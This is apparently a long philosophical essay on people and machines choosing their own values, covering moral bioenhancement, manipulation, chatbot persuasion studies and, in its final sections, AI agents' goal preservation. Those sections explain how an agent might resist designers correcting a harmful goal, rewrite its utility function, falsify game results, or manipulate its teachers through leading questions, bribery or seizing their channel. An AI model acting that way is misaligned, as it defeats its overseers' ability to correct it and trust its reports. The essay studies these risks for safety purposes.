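People acquire a taste for effort in both examples, but one person's effort leads the other to do less on the lake and more in the partnership. Heifetz and colleagues show, under assumptions that include a single equilibrium for each pair of types, that the direction in which tastes shift depends on whether the other person's action helps or harms, and on whether doing more makes it more worthwhile for the other to do more as well. It follows that, at least for small changes, the chosen values help both players when each responds to the other's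 doing more by also doing more, and hurt both when each responds by doing less. Housework can be like the lake. If one flatmate scrubs the kitchen, the other has less reason to, so each has a reason to become someone who doesn't mind the dirt.

But a change in values that helps both players can still harm other people. Two shops in a village both earn more if they both charge higher prices. If their owners learned to despise discounts, both would make more money, but their customers would pay more.

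### Hidden and faked values

These effects depend on people seeing each other's values. If the man on the lake doesn't know that the woman enjoys fishing, he won't fish less because of it, and her extra effort only lowers her earnings. When values are completely hidden, distorting them no longer changes how others act, so people who choose their values by material payoff have no reason to choose anything but selfish ones. This would help the two people on the lake, who would each earn 16 again, but it would hurt the partnership and hurt Gauthier's conditional cooperators even more.

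People's values are usually partly visible to others. Heifetz and colleagues also consider cases where people can see each other's preferences in only some encounters, or can signal their preferences at some loss to themselves. They conclude that selfish preferences need not prevail even when others can see them only imperfectly. Halpern and colleagues find that contentment works as a commitment if the other player has a high enough chance of noticing when someone drops it. If that chance is close to zero, the players return to the game's ordinary equilibria.

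Faking is a more serious problem for conditional cooperators. If selfish traders learn to imitate them perfectly, Olga will trust fake cooperators as often as real ones, so *q* equals *p* and the ratio is 1. The condition requires a ratio above 2 even when almost everyone is a conditional cooperator, so nobody gains by being one.

Greater control over values could make faking honesty either easier or harder. If people could change their values in an afternoon, a long record of honesty would be weaker evidence that someone is still honest than it is now. But a clinic might be able to certify that Olga had made herself honest, which no one can do today. Traders would probably trust the certificate only if the change was slow or impossible to reverse.

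Control over values could also reduce the need to fake them. A swindler has to keep up his act and risks getting caught. If becoming honest took less effort and risk than pretending, and honest people could show that they were honest, some swindlers might decide to change because they would make more money.

### Moral enhancement for a whole society

Bioethicists have argued about a similar problem on a much larger scale. In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu warned that if drugs or other methods made people cleverer, science would advance faster and more people would gain the power to cause "ultimate harm", such as the end of all worthwhile life on Earth. They thought people would also need moral enhancements, and that these should be obligatory if safe, because "those who should take them are least likely to be inclined to use them" (quoted in Carter, *Putting a Price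 on Empathy*, 2015).

The surveys support them to some extent. Empathy and kindness were the least popular of the 19 traits that Riis and his co-authors asked about, with 13% of people willing to enhance their empathy and 9% their kindness. The worry is also most serious for the kind of harm Persson and Savulescu have in mind. If one person in a million would release a deadly virus, and he is among the few who refuse treatment, a voluntary programme does nothing about that danger. But a compulsory programme would have to catch the same man, and he would have more reason than anyone to avoid it. Carter reports that the philosopher Vojin Rakić argues that even compulsion can never eliminate the possibility of ultimate harm, only keep it small, and that this isn't enough to justify compulsion.

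In *Voluntary moral enhancement and the survival-at-any-cost bias*, Rakić (2014) agrees with Persson and Savulescu that people often fail to do what they believe is right and that moral enhancement could help, but he wants it to be voluntary. He proposes that the state encourage it by offering people who enhance themselves lower taxes, school allowances for their children, retirement benefits and preferential treatment. Rakić recognises that the unenhanced might take advantage of enhanced people's greater empathy, and these incentives would also compensate for that risk.

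Olga and Ravi's game shows roughly how such a scheme could work. Suppose that enhancement makes people honest with everyone. A selfish person gets 2 more than an enhanced one when he meets someone honest, and 1 more when he meets a cheat. If a share *k* of the population is enhanced, staying selfish is worth an extra 1 + *k* per encounter on average, so the state has to pay slightly more than that. The payment rises from just over 1 to just over 2 as more people accept, because there are more honest people to cheat. The state can still afford it if everyone accepts, because each person can pay a little over 2 in tax and get it back as the reward, and they all end up with 3 instead of 1. But the people whom others most need to change, those who are especially good at cheating, will hold out for more.

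The state could instead leave people's values alone and fine them more than 2 for each act of cheating, which would also make honesty dominant. But fines require someone to catch the cheats, and a person who has become honest does not need watching. The case for paying people to change their values is therefore strongest where wrongdoing is hard to detect.

Michael Selgelid objected that rewards make people less free to refuse enhancement, because refusing means giving up the reward. Alan Wertheimer and Franklin Miller argue, about payments in general, that a genuine offer can't coerce anyone, since it adds an option and takes none away. They think an offer is a problem when it clouds someone's judgement so that he accepts what he would otherwise refuse. This seems a reasonable answer if the reward is modest, but less convincing if a poor family can't afford decent schooling without the allowance.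 However, Carter cites one study of clinical trials in which higher pay attracted rich people more than poor ones.

Carter's own objection is that people may find the offer insulting. People tend to be outraged by trades of something sacred for something like money, which psychologists call "taboo trade-offs". A tax rebate for changing their empathy may offend people who regard it as part of who they are. Carter would rather drop the incentives and present enhancement as enabling people to be themselves. But presenting it differently would not remove the advantage of staying selfish among honest people. It is also not clear that everyone would be offended, since governments already give tax relief for charitable donations without much outrage.

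In *Moral Enhancement as a Collective Action Problem*, Walter Glannon (2018) doubts that a moral enhancement programme could get enough people to take part. Many healthy people would have to join drug trials, and take risks for everyone's benefit, before anybody knew whether the drugs worked. The drugs would also have to affect most people's brains in a similar way. Even if the drugs were safe and effective, the programme would fail if enough people opted out, and forcing them to take part would take away their freedom.

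Glannon's analysis fits Olga and Ravi's game, but not every moral improvement needs a majority. The children of a violent father are safer as soon as he becomes calmer, whatever other parents do. In the partnership, a person gains by changing even if the other doesn't. Conditional cooperators need to make up only a fifth of the population when *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, or less if they can find each other. The problem Glannon describes is worst for unconditional kindness towards strangers who can exploit it, and for dangers that a single person could cause.

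John Harris has a more basic objection to moral enhancement, which is that it would take away the "freedom to fall". The phrase comes from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God made people able to stand but free to fall. Harris thinks there is no virtue in doing what one could not fail to do, and that freedom lies between knowing what is good and doing it. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he argues that the only reliable ways to improve people morally are old ones, such as upbringing and education, and methods that improve their thinking in general. He expects little from targeting moral emotions.

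Persson and Savulescu reply in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* with a dilemma. If people can be free even when prior causes fully determine whether they do what they think is good, then careful moral enhancement takes away no freedom, and its only effect is that they do what they think is good more often. If people are free only because nothing fully determines this, then their freedom limits what enhancement can do, and no enhancement can be completely effective. The argument shows that a morally reliable person can still be free, but not that *forcing* someone to become reliable preserves her freedom, since she had no say in whether to change.

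Douglas answers Harris differently in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*. He thinks Milton's line doesn't count against moral enhancement if it means only that people are capable of being moral. Someone can have this capacity and still want help with the temptations that stop her from using it. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* adds that Harris doesn't clearly separate freedom of action from freedom in one's motives. A man in handcuffs can't hit anyone, but his motives may be as bad as ever, so on Douglas's definition the handcuffs haven't morally enhanced him.

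Persson and Savulescu imagined a "God Machine" to test the limits of this freedom, a computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks those that would lead to atrocities. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they argue that the machine would leave people with extensive freedom, and that preventing harm to victims would justify what it took away. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, questions whether anything that denies people the chance to choose to be good can count as moral enhancement. He may be right about the term, but if the question is how well things go for everyone, the victims have the stronger claim, because they are mostly the ones who suffer when someone else uses the freedom to do wrong.

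Harris's objection is weaker when the change is voluntary. A woman who makes herself honest has used her freedom to do it, and afterwards she is no less free than someone who was always honest. Rakić thinks that compulsion would take away the freedom to act morally on purpose. According to *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, he even regards a compulsory programme as a form of ultimate harm. This seems exaggerated, since children don't consent to their upbringing either, and many become adults who act well on purpose. But children can question what their parents taught them, and a drug that removed the ability to question would be much harder to defend.

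A government could make treatment compulsory only for those who do the most harm. *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* describes the argument that psychopaths cause great damage and may benefit most from treatment, and that compelling them is easier to accept because offenders are already punished against their will. This would answer Persson and Savulescu's worry about volunteers without treating everybody. But punishment normally follows a crime, and someone with psychopathic traits may never have committed one. Treating only convicted offenders would avoid this injustice, but it would come too late to prevent a first offence, and releasing a deadly virus even once could be catastrophic.

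Parker Crutchfield (2019) takes compulsion a step further in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*. He argues that if moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, it is a matter of public health, and a secret programme would serve the values of public health, including liberty and equality, better than an open one. An open programme has to deal with people who refuse, perhaps by punishing them, while a secret one can leave them to live as they like. But people can't object to a programme they don't know about, correct its mistakes, or check that its officials are making them kinder rather than more obedient.

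Secrecy could also make the treatment fail. If it gave people Sen's assurance preferences, they would want to be honest only with others who were going to be honest, but nobody would know that the others had changed, so they might all go on cheating. A secret programme would work more reliably if it made people honest with everyone, but then anyone who knew about it and drank bottled water could cheat the rest and get 5 every time.

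## Manipulation of the choice by others

A secret programme of the kind Crutchfield defends would change people's values without asking them. Others can also change a person's values by influencing what she chooses to value, and they would gain far more from doing so if she had greater control over her values.

A shop that persuades a woman to buy a coat profits from one sale, but if it could persuade her to make herself care deeply about clothes, it might profit from her for decades. Similarly, a political party that gets her to value loyalty to it may have her votes, donations and volunteer time for life, rather than just her vote until the next election. This is hard to do at present, because such values take years to develop and she may lose interest along the way. If she could edit her values, the shop or the party would have to persuade her only once.

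Someone who was manipulated into making herself love a political leader may never complain. A man who buys a car with a faulty engine discovers the fault and wants his money back, but she does not discover that anything is wrong, because she now judges the change by the values it gave her. She will probably be grateful and may recommend the change to her friends.

But if the shop makes people love clothes, it also sends customers to its competitors, so it may not think the effort worthwhile. The people and organisations with the most to gain are those that can make themselves the object of the new value, such as a government, a cult or a large employer.

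### Why approval doesn't show that a value is one's own

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the state breeds people for fixed classes and trains them from infancy to like their own. While Beta children sleep, loudspeakers under their pillows play messages about how glad they are to be Betas. An adult Beta may like her work, want to go on liking it, and take a drug whenever she feels discontented. In Frankfurt's terms she has the will she wants to have, so she passes his test, although the state gave her both the desire and her approval of it.

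Adding another level of approval doesn't help. One could ask whether she is glad that she wants to like her work, but the state could train her to be glad of that too. Frankfurt accepted this consequence. He thought that circumstances beyond people's control shape everyone, and that whether those circumstances are natural forces or other people's designs makes no difference to a person's responsibility.

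Other philosophers think the history of a value matters. In John Christman's 1991 account, a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist its development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had. Her ability to reflect must also have been free from interference. If someone played the Beta the recordings from her childhood, she might well be grateful for them, but Christman can reply that the training also produced her gratitude, so it doesn't count.

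Alfred Mele, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), imagines two philosophers. Ann works very long hours because of values she has developed over many years. Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things, so the dean secretly has brainwashers give her Ann's values. Afterwards both women hold the same values and approve of them equally. Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous in having these values, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life and left her with values that she can't in practice give up. He makes an exception for people who arrange such a change themselves, so the values could be Beth's own if she had ordered the treatment after thinking it over.

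Anyone who used a pill to edit her own values would rely on this exception, since the pill bypasses her judgement as thoroughly as the brainwashers bypassed Beth's. The new values are hers because she decided to take the pill. A manipulator who steers that decision can therefore give her values that she appears to have chosen for herself.

Critics of historical accounts object that people don't choose the upbringing that gives them their first values. A girl whose parents taught her to be kind never agreed to it, and at two she had no developed judgement for them to bypass. If an unchosen origin disqualifies a value, nobody has values of their own, but if it doesn't, it is hard to say what is wrong with the loudspeakers, which also start before a child can object.

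A defender can point out that parents who answer their daughter's questions and let her meet people who disagree with them leave her able to reject their teaching later, as many children do. The Beta's training is meant to prevent this. But the difference is one of degree, and many ordinary families and schools fall somewhere in between.

Whether a value is a person's own also doesn't determine whether it is good for anyone else, since Beth may teach her students better after the brainwashing. For moral outcomes, the origin of a value matters mainly as evidence of how the person will treat others. Someone who manipulates a person's values usually wants something from her, and he has no particular reason to care how she will treat other people.

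### An argument, a slogan, a bonus and an ultimatum

Persuasion gives a person something to judge, while manipulation bypasses or exploits her judgement. Many real influences are hard to classify as one or the other. Suppose Maya, a nurse who can edit her values, is deciding whether to care more about her career and less about her friends.

A colleague tells Maya, accurately, that senior nurses can improve the care of thousands of patients, and he also tells her what the job did to his marriage. She can check what he says and weigh it up, so this is persuasion even if he badly wants her to agree. But an honest speaker can't ensure that his listener uses her judgement. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, distinguish being convinced by someone's reasons from deferring, which means believing something because of who said it. In one of their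 studies, participants received moral advice from a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The model gave good reasons for its recommendation, absurd reasons or none. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, though absurd ones may have put people off. People therefore seem to have accepted the advice because it sounded good enough. If Maya treats her colleague's argument in the same way, she has hardly judged it for herself, even though he was honest with her.

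Then Maya sees an advertisement in which a clinic tells her to become the leader she has always been. Like the taglines that made people more willing to take enhancement drugs, it presents a change as a return to her real self. It works by pleasing her, and gives her no evidence that she has ever been a leader. One test for manipulation is whether the advertisement would still move her if she saw how it worked. Colburn similarly asks whether an adaptive preference could survive if the person who has it knew its cause. The test isn't decisive, because people know that advertisements flatter them and still respond.

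Maya's hospital offers £5,000 to any nurse who makes herself more ambitious. The hospital makes the offer openly, and she can judge whether the money is worth it. The money gives her a reason to become ambitious but no reason to think that ambition is worth having. If she accepts, she will believe in her career afterwards just as sincerely as if her colleague had convinced her. The hospital will have paid her to change her values without manipulating her or persuading her that she ought to be ambitious.

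Finally, her partner says he will leave unless she stops caring so much about work. If he can't live with her hours and means what he says, he is telling her something she needs to know. If he doesn't intend to leave but knows she is terrified of being alone, he is manipulating her. He might also mean the threat but make it mainly to frighten her. Then she understands what he is doing, but that doesn't make his demand easier to refuse. This is closer to coercion than to manipulation, and it could distort her choice just as badly.

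### Legitimate and illegitimate changes

People's values change all the time in response to other people, so a rule against all such influence would be unworkable. Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, describes three kinds of change, in which a person replaces one value with another, adds a new value, or refines one she already holds. In the series of essays that includes this one, Ammann argues that whether a change is legitimate depends on how it comes about, not on whether the new value is good. It depends most on how far the person directs the process herself, including whether she can slow, stop or redirect it.

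Her examples are three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to jazz, and he could stop whenever he likes. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love jazz. Finley becomes obsessed with jazz after a video platform keeps recommending clips about it. Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's isn't. Finley's is harder to classify. Nobody forces Finley to watch, but the company chooses its recommendations largely to make money, and the stream of videos may make it harder to stop and think.

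This account covers Maya's ultimatum better than a simple ban on manipulation does, because a frightened person may understand what is happening and still be unable to control it. It also counts against editing values quickly, because someone who takes a pill controls only the decision to take it, while Daniel can change his mind at every concert.

Ammann accepts that judging changes by how they come about would sometimes rule out good ones, such as pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful without asking them. If moral outcomes are what matter, this is a serious loss, and the rule makes sense only if people with access to such buttons would usually press worse ones. That seems likely, since someone who can make everyone peaceful can probably also make everyone obedient.

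### What chatbots have changed so far

A video platform chooses what Finley sees next, but a chatbot can also answer a person's doubts one by one. Researchers have tested how well chatbots change people's opinions, moral judgements and, in one study, values. The effects vary greatly in how long they last.

The largest experiments concern opinions and donations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Some of the human persuaders were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chosen the topics, and done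 about eight hours of paid research. These debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and participants seemed largely unable to tell which was which. Even an honest AI might therefore give people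 more claims than they can check, leaving them little chance to use their judgement.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants about the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When people from the fourth experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, their earlier conversation with the AI had no detectable effect on how much they gave. A lasting change in how much they valued helping children should have affected that second gift.

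In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. Participants then discussed half of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. It argued for leniency if a person's rating was above five and for strictness if it was below five. About two weeks later, 47 people rated the acts again. For the acts the chatbot had tried to change, high ratings had fallen from about 7.5 to 6.8, and low ratings, which 26 people had given, had risen from 3.2 to 4.7. Ratings of acts that participants hadn't discussed in moral terms stayed about the same.

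The sample is small, and the design makes the chatbot's effect hard to isolate. When people rate something twice, their extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle by chance, which is also where the chatbot was pushing them. The comparison ratings started near the middle on average, so they would show less of this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as an explanation. Despite the paper's title, they measured judgements of particular acts, not values. A person can decide that a promotion was less outrageous than she thought without caring any less about fairness. Participants' views on punishment also changed much less consistently than their judgements of the acts.

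Other studies of moral judgements and attitudes support the same conclusion but provide little evidence about values. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) tested 165 people on moral dilemmas in which an AI or a group of people gave answers that contradicted generally accepted norms. An AI that explained its answers swayed participants about as much as a human majority did. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from political values. The chatbots changed some attitudes, especially among people with moderate views, but people with more extreme views sometimes held to them more firmly.

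The study that comes closest to measuring values found a change that disappeared almost at once. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas between personal and social concerns, such as whether to take a better job in a city far from one's partner. After each of three dilemmas, participants filled in part of a standard values questionnaire, rating from 1 to 6 how much they resembled various people. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written text about the same considerations.

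Compared with the readers, those who had talked to a chatbot moved 0.31 to 0.43 points towards personal values. They gave more weight to values such as achievement and power, but their stated concern for others didn't fall by a comparable amount. By the third dilemma, which they handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. A value that guides many choices should last until the next task, so the chatbots probably changed what people had in mind rather than what they cared about. The conversations also took a few minutes longer than the reading, which may explain part of the effect.

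Changes in people's values can last longer when someone sets out to cause them. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment without a chatbot, in which a 30-minute exercise targeting particular values had effects that were still detectable four weeks later. Nobody in their own study was trying to change participants' values, so it shows little about the effect a chatbot designed to change them could have.

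Experiments can't show how often people in daily life ask chatbots what to value. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to screen 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for users who handed over their moral judgement, for example by saying that they trusted only Claude's ethical guidance. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But if a chatbot had a hundred million conversations a day and one in ten thousand was severe, there would be 10,000 severe cases a day.

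Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user's value judgements had become distorted, but they had to rely on signs within the conversation, such as regret. Some users who had sent messages that Claude drafted later said the words weren't really theirs, and the researchers took this as a sign that the users' *actions* had gone against their values. Someone whose values had changed completely would have nothing to regret. The method can therefore detect people whom a chatbot has influenced against their will, but it would miss someone like the Beta.

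Companies may also profit from influence that users enjoy. Users gave more approving feedback than usual to conversations that put them at risk of losing touch with reality or with their own values. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people who discussed a conflict with a flattering AI became less willing to resolve the conflict, but trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again. The study measured intentions rather than values, but a company that trains its chatbot to please people could still make them more self-centred without anyone planning it.

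These studies show that chatbots can change opinions and judgements, at least for a while, but not that they have given anyone lasting new values. Control over values would make the temporary effects more dangerous. Rahman and colleagues' participants returned to normal by the next task because nothing fixed their new priorities in place. If they could have edited their values just after the ten-minute conversation, some might have made themselves permanently more ambitious.

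### Whether control would also protect people

The same control over values could help people resist manipulation. A man who has left a cult may keep craving the leader's approval for years, but if he could edit his values, he might lose the craving in a day. People could also protect themselves in advance. Someone about to join a hospital that rewards ambition could lock in her concern for her patients so that no bonus or slogan could weaken it. If many people did this, manipulators might stop trying.

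But the man has already turned against the cult. The Beta is more like Anna, who could go back after learning to love ease but wouldn't want to. The power to undo changes therefore protects people mainly from clumsy manipulation, which changes what they want but leaves them disapproving of their new desires. A more thorough manipulator would also make them approve of those desires, so they would have no wish to undo the change.

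Fixing one's values in advance avoids this problem but, like a veto held by an earlier self, locks in any mistakes in them. In *Premise one*, Ammann argues that people have to be able to change their values because they start life without a full picture of the world and sometimes meet situations they didn't foresee and have no settled attitude about. In one of her examples, Clara thinks honesty means not knowingly saying false things, and later comes to see that it also rules out misleading people in other ways. If Clara had fixed her first idea of honesty, she might go on deceiving people with carefully chosen truths and still feel honest.

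People with fixed values would also resist honest arguments as firmly as slogans. Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of values nor prevent legitimate ones. A chatbot that encouraged its users to lock in their present values would fail that standard, even if it never tried to change those values.

People might not think of making their values permanent until they felt threatened, and by then someone may already have influenced them. A manipulator who had changed a victim's values would have good reason to recommend making them permanent, since this would protect the new values from anyone who tried to change them back.

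A waiting period, which protects people from passing moods, would be a compromise. Even a day would probably have outlasted the shift that Rahman and colleagues measured, and most of the AI's effect on opinions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had gone after several months. Maya could still make herself more ambitious if her colleague's argument seemed as good in the spring as it had in the autumn. Waiting works less well against anyone or anything that can talk to her every day, such as her partner, her employer or a chatbot, because they can renew their influence until the wait is over.

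## Artificial agents that could set their own goals

People can change their values only slowly or crudely, but a program that could read and rewrite its own code could change its values very precisely. Suber imagined machines with this power that were intelligent enough to count as persons, and argued that they would have "a genuine form of autonomy" over their desires that people lack. A drinker who wants to stop has to resist cravings day after day, whereas a machine that knew which lines of code produced a craving could delete them, which would take patience but no willpower.

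The hard part would be knowing which lines of code to change. Suber thought a machine could probably work out how to enlarge its memory, but would need a lot of trial and error to learn to make funnier jokes. He considered that about as dangerous as trial and error in brain surgery. A misplaced parenthesis could leave the machine unable to understand the damage, let alone repair it.

A machine that survived its experiments could still end up with desires it never meant to have. It rewrites some code to satisfy one desire and acquires another as a side effect, then rewrites more code to satisfy the new one, and so on. Suber called this "desire surfing". He saw no reason why the series should stop, or why it should avoid desires the machine would once have found despicable. Unlike Gandhi, who knew which way each pill would move him, the machine may not foresee how a rewrite will change its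 desires. In one of Suber's examples, a machine sets out to become less narcissistic and more considerate, but ends up pursuing its own ends at other people's expense, even through violence.

### Why an agent might not change its goals

Most writers on AI safety begin with a simpler agent than Suber's. It has a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, and it chooses the action with the highest expected number. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that such an agent would normally protect its utility function. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), a lecture transcript, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If a malicious arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning them, it would spend its whole future working against what it now values. It therefore has a reason to refuse, much as Gandhi refuses the pill that would make him a murderer.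 Omohundro called this kind of tendency a "drive", which his *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) uses to mean a tendency that an advanced system will have unless something explicitly counteracts it.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restricts the argument for goal preservation to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. A chess program has reason to give up an opening that keeps losing, but no such reason to give up the goal of winning. He adds that for software, keeping a goal can matter more than survival, because the original loses little by being switched off if an exact duplicate will carry on with the same goal.

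Both writers allow exceptions. An agent might delete part of a utility function that takes up a lot of storage and will probably never affect a decision. It might also change its goals because others care what they are. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later paper by Omohundro, suggests that criminal systems might accept law-abiding goals to avoid incarceration. An agent might also change its goals strategically, for example by coming to value its own promises so that partners will trust them. Haggstrom (2020) thinks that some aspects of Omohundro and Bostrom's theory need careful scrutiny where an AI has to deal with other agents. Bostrom also mentions an agent whose final goal is to become compassionate. Its own values would give it a reason to change, as they would for a person who wants to be kinder.

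A more basic objection is that giving up a goal may not be a mistake even by the agent's own standards. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that an agent that abandons its goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to it. In one of their examples, as simplified by a critic in a forum discussion of the paper, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day, and she doesn't press it. She paints on the first day and stops on the second, but by then she no longer has the goal, so she never neglects it while she has it.

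The critic replies that Marian makes a mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that moment and has to keep the goal to get one. This seems right if wanting a blue wall includes caring whether the wall will be blue. Southan and his co-authors use a narrower notion of a goal, on which a goal gives an agent no reason to care about failures that will happen after the agent has lost it. In the discussion, Southan accepts that an AI could still keep its goals for other reasons. Predicting what a particular machine will do requires knowing how it scores a future in which its goals have changed.

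### Three ways to score the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) mathematically analyses agents that can change their own utility functions. In one example, designers build an agent to play chess through a text interface. A bug lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives the maximum score whatever happens.

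This simplified version uses made-up numbers. The agent will play ten games, and its present utility function gives 1 for each win and 0 for anything else. If it keeps this function, it will win six games. If it enters the command, it will no longer have a reason to choose good moves, and it will win only one.

| Agent | Score for keeping its goal | Score for changing it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
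| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have then. After the command, every game counts as a success, so it expects 10 successes. The ignorant agent uses its present utility function but doesn't foresee that a new one would change how it plays. It expects six wins with or without the command and might enter it by accident. The realistic agent also uses its present function but foresees that it would play badly after the command.

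In the general case, a realistic agent at time *t* maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ *uₜ*(*hₖ*),

where *hₖ* is everything that has happened up to step *k*, *uₜ* is the agent's present utility function, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. A hedonistic agent replaces *uₜ* with *uₖ₊₁*, the function it will have just after step *k*. An ignorant agent keeps *uₜ* but predicts *hₖ* as if its present way of choosing actions would continue.

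In the model of chosen outlooks, a realistic agent resembles someone with a λ of 1, who judges every change by her present values, and a hedonistic agent resembles someone with a λ of 0, who considers only how content she would be afterwards. Anna gave up helping people because she gave some weight to that later contentment. The hedonistic agent doesn't even need to find a pleasant way of life, because it can choose any utility function. Its only remaining concern may be to stop anyone from restoring its old goal. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent could be hard to stop, although it might equally not care whether people shut it down.

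A realistic agent whose initial way of choosing actions is optimal will provably make only harmless changes to itself, such as speeding up its calculations. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each change will do, which Suber's machine doesn't. The proof also covers only changes to the agent itself, so a realistic agent could still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

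Everitt and colleagues conclude that safety against self-modification is little consolation if the agent's original goals are bad. A realistic agent will resist designers who discover that they gave it a harmful goal, for the same reason that the hired killer refuses to become gentle. If its designers meant its goals to change as it learned more, it may rewrite itself so that it stops learning.

### Agents that steer their own moral education

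Designers could instead build an agent that is unsure which values are right and learns them from people. Such an agent could control what it ended up valuing without rewriting its code, by influencing what people taught it. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes several ways. The agent could ask leading questions, choose whom to ask, or wait to ask until someone was tired. In extreme cases it could bribe people, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers it wanted.

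Armstrong shows how a small design error can lead to such behaviour. In one example, an agent thinks that baking people cakes and killing them are equally likely to be right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which is right. It will accept either answer.

Suppose the agent judges its later actions by its present, undecided values, under which a cake and a death are each worth half a point. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths and score 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to bake one cake, scoring 0.5, or cause three deaths, scoring 1.5. Its expected score from asking is only 1, so it doesn't ask.

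Armstrong corrects this by having the agent score each possible future by the values that would be right in that future. One cake is then worth 1 if the answer is cake, and three deaths are worth 3 if the answer is death. Asking is worth 2 on average and staying undecided is worth 1.5, so the agent asks. But if the agent has already worked out that the programmer will say cake, asking is worth only 1, so it avoids the question and kills three people. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have strongly preferred to ask. A man behaves in much the same way if he never looks up how farmers keep pigs because he suspects that he would then give up bacon.

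The remedy is a rule that Armstrong calls "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give any set of values later must equal the probability it gives that set now. An agent that knows it will be told that cake is right must already believe that cake is right, so it gains nothing by not asking. An answer may still surprise the agent, but the agent can't predictably push its values in one direction.

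Armstrong also requires the rule to hold given any fact that the agent might learn, because otherwise the agent could still prefer not to know something. Suppose that it will be able to make three of either cake or death but only one of the other, and doesn't yet know which. It then learns that the harder option is the right one. Cake and death are still equally likely to be right, so the original rule is satisfied, but the agent will now score only 1 instead of an expected 1.5 and would rather not have known.

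He also describes an "indifferent" agent, which pursues one utility function until its designers make an authorised change and another afterwards. It gains nothing by blocking the change or causing it. This would let designers correct their mistakes, though one commenter in the forum discussion thinks attempts to describe such agents mathematically have not yet been satisfactory.

### What present models seem to value

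Developers train today's language models on text and then on examples and ratings of good answers. They don't write in a utility function, so whether the models have anything like values is an empirical question. In *Utility Engineering* (February 2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, gave each outcome an average utility and a spread, and checked how well these numbers predicted the models' choices. The predictions were more accurate for larger models, as if those models had more consistent preferences.

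The researchers estimated that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. No developer is likely to have intended either preference. If these are real values, models can acquire goals that nobody chose.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that small changes in the format of a question could greatly alter the values that models appeared to hold. They also argued that forcing GPT-4o to choose between lives can produce an apparent ranking, which weakens when the model is allowed to answer that it has no preference. A person forced to name a favourite among her children might also answer consistently without having a favourite.

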